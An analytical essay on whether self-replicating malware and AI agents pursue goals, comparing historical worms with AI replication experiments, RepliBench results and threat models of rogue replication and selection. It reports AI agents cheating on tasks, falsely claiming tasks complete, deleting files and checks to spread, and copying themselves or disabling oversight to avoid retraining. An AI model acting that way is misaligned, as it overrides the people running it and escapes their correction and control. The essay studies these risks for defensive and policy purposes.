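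Researchers could test that. They could start many lines of copies on an isolated network with the same weights and instructions, including an order to stop at a certain signal, and let each copy add to its notes. In half the lines, they would pass on the notes of a randomly chosen copy, and in the other half, the notes of the copy that had spread fastest. Every ten generations, they would send the signal to a sample of copies from each line and count how many stopped. If obedience fell only in the lines that inherited the fastest copy's notes, selection would be the likely cause. If it fell equally in both groups, the accumulation of notes would be a better explanation.

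### Removal without an off switch

According to Zhou and Freeman, defenders would struggle to remove a botnet of small models because they couldn't stop it by disabling any one part. This difficulty doesn't depend on whether the models have a goal. Computers infected with Conficker C could pass updates directly to one another in 2009, and Conficker stayed on many computers for years without representing its own survival. When a botnet doesn't depend on any single server, defenders have to deal with the infected devices, whatever software is running on them.

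Engadget reports that Anthropic suggests that internet providers warn customers about infections and restrict them to a short list of safe websites, as some providers did against Mirai. Anthropic also points to a British law against easily guessed default passwords. Both measures would work as well against malware that follows a script as against malware that can plan, provided the latter had no other way onto the device.

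A represented objective would matter if the malware looked for that other way. Qwen3.5-9B's results on eight kinds of hardware show some of the flexibility it would need, but the researchers didn't test their models against real security controls. A planner would also be slow to respond on cheap devices. At 0.39 tokens a second, a 2,000-token plan takes about 85 minutes to write, while two simple processes that check on each other every minute can undo a technician's work within about a minute.

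## Which dangers depend on malware having a goal

The table gives the answers to the four questions for the main cases so far.

| Case | Is survival represented? | Do the means change when they fail? | Where does the aim come from? | How is survival traded against other aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Barely: a marker for copies due to quit | Only among methods written in advance | Its programmer | By a fixed rule |
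| Conficker | No | Only if its programmers send new code | Its programmers | By a fixed rule |
| Mirai | No | Only if someone revises the code | Its author and later operators | By a fixed rule |
| Tierra and Avida programs | No | Not in one program, but populations change | Selection among copies | Copying wins over lasting |
| Morris II | No: the text describes an action | No sign of it | The attacker | Nothing weighs them |
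| Toronto worm | Only as a means to spreading, which its prompts describe | Yes, partly because the harness forces it | The researchers | It put spreading ahead of a list of forbidden machines |
| Palisade's agents | Only as a working copy that the prompt asks for | Probably, but nobody blocked a route to check | The researchers | Some models refused to copy |
| Fudan system | Yes, in the prompt | Yes: it deleted files to make room | The researchers | Other services lost out |
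| Claude copies sharing a server | No: they protected their work | Yes | Inferred from the task | Many gave up their work in a truce |
| Small models on household devices | Only as spreading, in the researchers' instructions | To some extent, across types of hardware | The researchers | Untested |

None of these cases gives good evidence that a program valued survival for its own sake. In each case where an aim of spreading or lasting was written down, a person wrote it. The Toronto worm's automatic restart is only a partial exception, because it served an aim the researchers had assigned.

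The cases differ most in how their methods change. Older worms got new methods only when somebody wrote them, and the evolved programs got new ones from copying errors over many generations. Systems with a language model could find new methods within a single run. We know least about how these systems weigh survival against other aims, because few researchers have tested them in situations where the two conflict.

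Flexibility can also exist without a represented objective, as in Avida, where a population got around a test that none of its programs understood. So dangers may differ in whether they depend on malware having a goal.

### Damage from spreading alone

NotPetya, which Russia released in 2017 to damage Ukraine, may have been the most expensive cyberattack ever. It wiped the whole disk of an infected computer, including the operating system, which a program trying to stay there would be very unlikely to do.

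*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), puts the cost at roughly $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti found only one study that explained its method. That study added up the losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. It also compared companies further down those firms' supply chains with similar companies that the attack hadn't affected, and estimated another $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

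That estimate could be too high, because rivals may have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections were. Halstead and Righetti made a second estimate from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, and got only $2.6 billion worldwide. They trust this less, which seems right, since the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" in the same article. Probably only the order of magnitude is reliable.

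Luck also affected how much damage NotPetya did. It got into the network of the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and Maersk came close to losing all its data. One backup server, in Ghana, escaped because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack. To explain all this, we need to know what the people behind NotPetya wanted and how the worm copied itself, but we don't need to suppose that the worm wanted anything.

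The same is true of how much worse such an attack could be. WannaCry, another 2017 worm, infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, before a researcher found a way to stop most of the damage. Another eight hours at that rate would have meant 24 million infections and, if costs rose in proportion, $210 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti think this is too high, because defenders would have disconnected machines and a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to shut down. They put the worst case at around $100 billion, partly because the insurer Lloyd's estimated $85 to $193 billion for three hypothetical attacks.

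They mainly ask how AI would change the risk. They think the hardest part of making such a worm is writing an "elite exploit", which is code that breaks into software running on more than 10 million systems and takes control at administrator level or above, without the victim clicking on anything. Their model combines estimates of how many attackers could make such a worm, how many would be willing to release one, and how much damage it would do.

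They also surveyed security experts and forecasters with strong records, with only 17 to 21 respondents per round. One scenario assumed no further progress in AI. In the other, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use an AI model to write an elite exploit within three months, and anyone could download that model without safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | AI helps write elite exploits |
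|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, forecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, forecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The survey's dollar figures look too high. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, which is well under $1 billion a year when spread over 2009 to 2025. Halstead and Righetti, who ran the survey, also find its baseline implausible. The increase of two to five times is more believable, although it depends on a handful of people's judgement. In Halstead and Righetti's own model, the extra damage from the first major worm is $1 to $10 billion a year. They ran the survey before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which is much better at writing exploits than earlier models, and they now think the respondents' predicted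 dates for this kind of AI help were too late.

The model covers only worms that can't use AI to rewrite their own code after release. Only people have goals in this model, and the expected damage is still billions of dollars a year.

### Malware that finds another way back

Computer viruses copied themselves long before language models existed. A theoretical biologist who blogs as alexwasburne therefore thinks the danger of self-replicating AI models comes from their wider range of abilities. That range matters a good deal when defenders try to remove them.

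Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 percent of patches for widely used software are in place within three months of release. A worm that depends on one flaw could still enter 10 percent of machines. If owners patched each flaw independently, a worm that could use any of five flaws could enter 41 percent of machines, and one that could use any of ten could enter 65 percent. The real figures for five and ten flaws would be lower, because owners who miss one patch tend to miss others.

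A programmer could equip a worm to exploit ten flaws before releasing it. The Toronto worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model was trained, so its list could grow. It used these flaws to spread. After the researchers' incomplete shutdown, a remaining copy spread again, but it could have done so without detecting that the others were gone.

An agent with a harmless task could be just as hard to remove. If a company told an agent to keep a list of all the company's printers, the agent might look for a new login every time a technician closed the old one. It would need a represented objective, or something that worked as well, but that objective would be to list printers rather than to survive.

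A wish to survive would make removal harder in one respect. An agent that wants a complete list has no reason to stay once it has one, so the technician could let it finish, but an agent that wants to go on existing would never finish. An agent instructed to copy itself to as many machines as possible would never finish either, and a worm is much more likely to have that instruction than a wish to survive.

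### Selection without anyone's intention

Malware could also become harder to remove without anyone planning it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that evolution will tend to favour AI systems that spread in ways that harm people. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three because companies will adapt models to different jobs, build new models from old ones and imitate whichever do best.

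In one of his examples, most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, but a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The agent with the looser rule has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Lawless AI can therefore become common even if no one wants it.

Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behaviour spreads their own information, often in ways that harm others. A lion that kills another male's cubs helps spread its own genes without intending to, and an AI system could likewise spread its information without intending anything. If the argument is right, selection could cause harm through systems that don't represent any objective.

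An objection in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) is that Hendrycks argues in words where he needs a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. Hendrycks does appeal to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar{w}}$$

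To apply it to malware, let *z* be 1 for a program that resists removal and 0 for one that doesn't. *w* is the number of copies a program leaves, and Δ*z* is the average difference in *z* between a program and its copies. A bar over a letter means the population average. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes during copying.

The table starts with 10 percent of programs resisting removal. Ordinary programs leave one copy each.

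| Situation | Copies left by a resisting program | Share that resists after one generation |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance helps a program spread | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| People get rid of programs that resist | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| Resistance helps, but developers remove it from half of the copies | 1.5 | 7.1% |

If resistance helped and nobody intervened, resisting programs would make up 99 percent of the population after 17 generations. But the equation holds in all three situations, so we can't use it to predict which one will occur. The outcome depends on whether resisting programs leave more copies and whether people correct the copies, which Hendrycks and his critics dispute.

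In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to assume that resistance would help an AI system survive when people choose which systems to keep. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for obedience and against aggression. They also argue that natural selection explains less when designers plan changes, make large leaps and borrow ideas from unrelated products, as AI developers do.

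These are good objections to Hendrycks's story about companies, but they are much weaker when applied to malware. Nobody breeds worms to be docile towards the people whose computers they infect. Defenders remove the copies they can find, leaving those they can't. A criminal may prefer malware that obeys him, but his preference stops mattering once he loses control of it. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they went "feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision.

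Most malware lacks the variation that natural selection needs, so Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only a marginal case of it. The LessWrong post *Darwin's LLMs* likewise points out that some replicators don't lead to natural selection. Agents that edit their own files or pass on notes, as small models did in the October 2026 experiments, could supply that variation. No experiment has yet shown such agents evolving to resist removal, so this danger remains hypothetical.

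Even if self-replicating agents did evolve, they might not acquire a goal of surviving. Evolution produced people, but according to If Anyone Builds It's *A lot of people want kids*, most people don't care about genetic fitness itself. They care about things like friendship, love and children, and they were happy to have sex without reproducing once technology made that possible. Similarly, agents that had spread because they were good at making money might end up wanting money. They could be dangerous, but a defender would be wrong to expect them to put protecting every copy above everything else.

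Selection might also favour programs too simple to have goals. alexwasburne, applying ecology to competition between AI tools, cites a rule that when species compete for one scarce resource, the species that can reproduce on the least of it wins. For programs competing for hijacked TV boxes, that resource could be computing power, and a script needs far less of it than a language model. Programs that plan might still survive if they could break into devices that scripts couldn't, because they wouldn't have to compete with scripts for those devices.

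### Taking power on purpose

A worm that nobody can remove could do enormous damage without taking control of anything. But if software seized a country's payment system and defended it against the people trying to get it back, we would have to explain that behavior by a particular kind of goal.

The software would have to represent the outcome, because its opponents would keep doing things no programmer had foreseen. The aim would also have to be general. An agent whose only aim is to rewrite an application in Rust has some use for control of a server, hardly any for control of a bank, and none for either once the work is done. Finally, the aim would have to last for months, through new copies, new hardware and perhaps new models. The Toronto worm's aim lasted for a week because the harness kept writing it into the prompt.

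METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, described a danger like this in its 2024 "rogue replication" threat model, in which agents outside human control obtain money and computing power, run more copies of themselves and avoid being shut down. These agents already have an aim before they replicate, and having more copies helps them pursue it.

A 2026 report from METR examines rogue deployments inside AI companies, where a model might take computing power for its own use. *Landmark new METR report*, 80,000 Hours' discussion of the findings, suggests that the motive comes from training, because developers reward models for solving problems by any means available, or at least for convincing people that they have. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, often in ways METR thought humans wouldn't consider.

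An agent that cheats on a task might well take more computing power than its developers allowed, but it would do so to complete that task. Cheating is therefore evidence that the agent represents an aim, and much weaker evidence that the aim is general or lasting. A model that cheats on every task has a general habit, which is worrying, but it may have no plan for using the computing power after the task ends.

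People could also deliberately give malware a lasting goal. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect states to build agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. A state might order an agent to retaliate if an enemy destroyed the state's government, and there could then be nobody left to call it off. Software can also keep copying itself without the fuel and ammunition that a runaway battlefield weapon would eventually need.

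Dubber and Lazar think this danger will arrive long before any superintelligence. They know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they admit that its decision-making component is the least developed. If they are right, an agent could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a lasting goal that it represents internally but that a defence ministry gave it. That wouldn't be a seizure of power, though, because an agent that wrecks an electricity grid on orders needn't have the goal of controlling anything afterwards.

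### Ability and inclination

Researchers can test for the skills in METR's threat model without knowing a system's goals. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, divides these skills into four groups.

| Skill | Example of a task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud computing account, or pass an identity check | Good with cloud companies' websites and cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check |
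| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server past security measures | Succeeded against simple security, but struggled against more realistic defences |
| Replicating | Set up a copy that can then set up another | Struggled |
| Persisting | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled to keep agents running reliably |

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), the paper behind these tests, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 task families, and in nine families on the hardest versions.

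If attempts are independent, a model can reach that standard by succeeding in about 6.7 percent of them. At that rate, an agent that had to get through four stages would succeed about once in 50,000 times with one try at each stage, and about once in 16 times with ten tries at each. The agent's chances therefore depend heavily on whether a failed attempt gets it caught.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and later models improved quickly in Palisade's copying test, so current models would probably score far higher than this. AISI also expected models to get better at the identity check soon, because image generation was improving.

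According to AISI, a model that can't do every task probably can't replicate by itself. Even a model that can do them all separately might not manage the whole sequence.

A perfect score wouldn't show that a model would replicate unasked, because the testers ask it to do the tasks. Suppose two models each run 100 million sessions. The first tries to replicate once in 10 million sessions and succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts, so it replicates eight times. The second tries once in 10,000 sessions and succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, so it replicates 500 times. A test of ability would rank the first model higher, even though the second replicates more often.

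Testers can watch for unprompted attempts, but rare ones are easy to miss. If they saw none in 10,000 ordinary sessions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000. Over 100 million sessions, that rate would produce 30,000 attempts.

A model may also score low on a test of ability because it won't do a task that it could do. AISI saw models claim to have completed tasks without doing anything, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts that seemed unethical.

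AISI suggests that current models may stay under human control more because they lack the ability to escape than because they lack the motivation. It cites experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere, either to achieve a goal they had been given or to protect their existing values from retraining. These experiments show that models can seek independence as a means to another end, but not how often they would do so during ordinary work. The shutdown experiments suggest that clear instructions can make a large difference.

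### Is the question only verbal?

Whether NotPetya had a goal is mostly a question about how to use the word. Once we know what the worm did, saying that it had a goal seems to add nothing, since the losses it caused are the same however we describe it. This also applies to whether we say that the Avida population had a goal or only that it changed.

But defenders have to work out what a piece of malware will do next, and that depends on what produces its behaviour.

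| What keeps the malware going | After defenders close one route | If they change its written instructions | Whose choices to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed routine | It can use only the other routes already in its code | It has no written aim to change | The programmers and operators |
| Selection among varying copies | Copies that don't need that route become more common | The altered copy may lose out to the others | Whoever released it or let it keep spreading |
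| A language model with a written aim | It may find a new route in the same run | It will probably follow the new aim | Whoever wrote the aim, and whoever gave the agent its access |
| A language model with an aim from training | It may find a new route in the same run | It may ignore the change or undo it | The developer, as well as the people who used it |

WannaCry shows how much the first of these differences can matter. Before encrypting a computer's files, the worm tried to reach a page at a meaningless web address, and it left the files alone if it succeeded. A researcher registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. The worm kept checking the address even though doing so now defeated its programmers' purpose. Some computers remained at risk only because a firewall or internet provider blocked them from reaching the address.

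The Toronto worm, by contrast, sometimes deleted a check that was stopping its new copies. A version of WannaCry with that ability might have done the same. Defenders who believed they faced such a worm would be unwise to rely on the web address alone, and would use the time it gave them to patch machines.

Changing an instruction is also a practical test that defenders could run on an infected machine they had seized and isolated. Even if the new instruction stopped that copy, they would still have to reach the other copies, which might restore the old instruction. If the copy kept trying to spread, they would need to look at its code, its notes and the model's training.

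It is less clear whether responsibility depends on malware having a goal. Dubber and Lazar cite Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", because the machine isn't a moral agent and there may be no person we can justly blame for what it does. A represented objective wouldn't make malware a moral agent either. Finding one is therefore no reason to blame the program instead of the people behind it, but it may change which people we consider blaming.

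If a hand-written worm caused harm, we would first hold responsible the person who released it. A court upheld Morris's conviction even though his worm did far more than he had wanted. The people who released NotPetya are responsible for the damage to Maersk, whether or not they ever thought about the company.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent spreads in order to complete some other task. A user who asked only for an application in a new programming language could fairly say they hadn't asked for malware. The developer would have a weaker excuse if it had rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means and had already seen the model attack other agents in tests.
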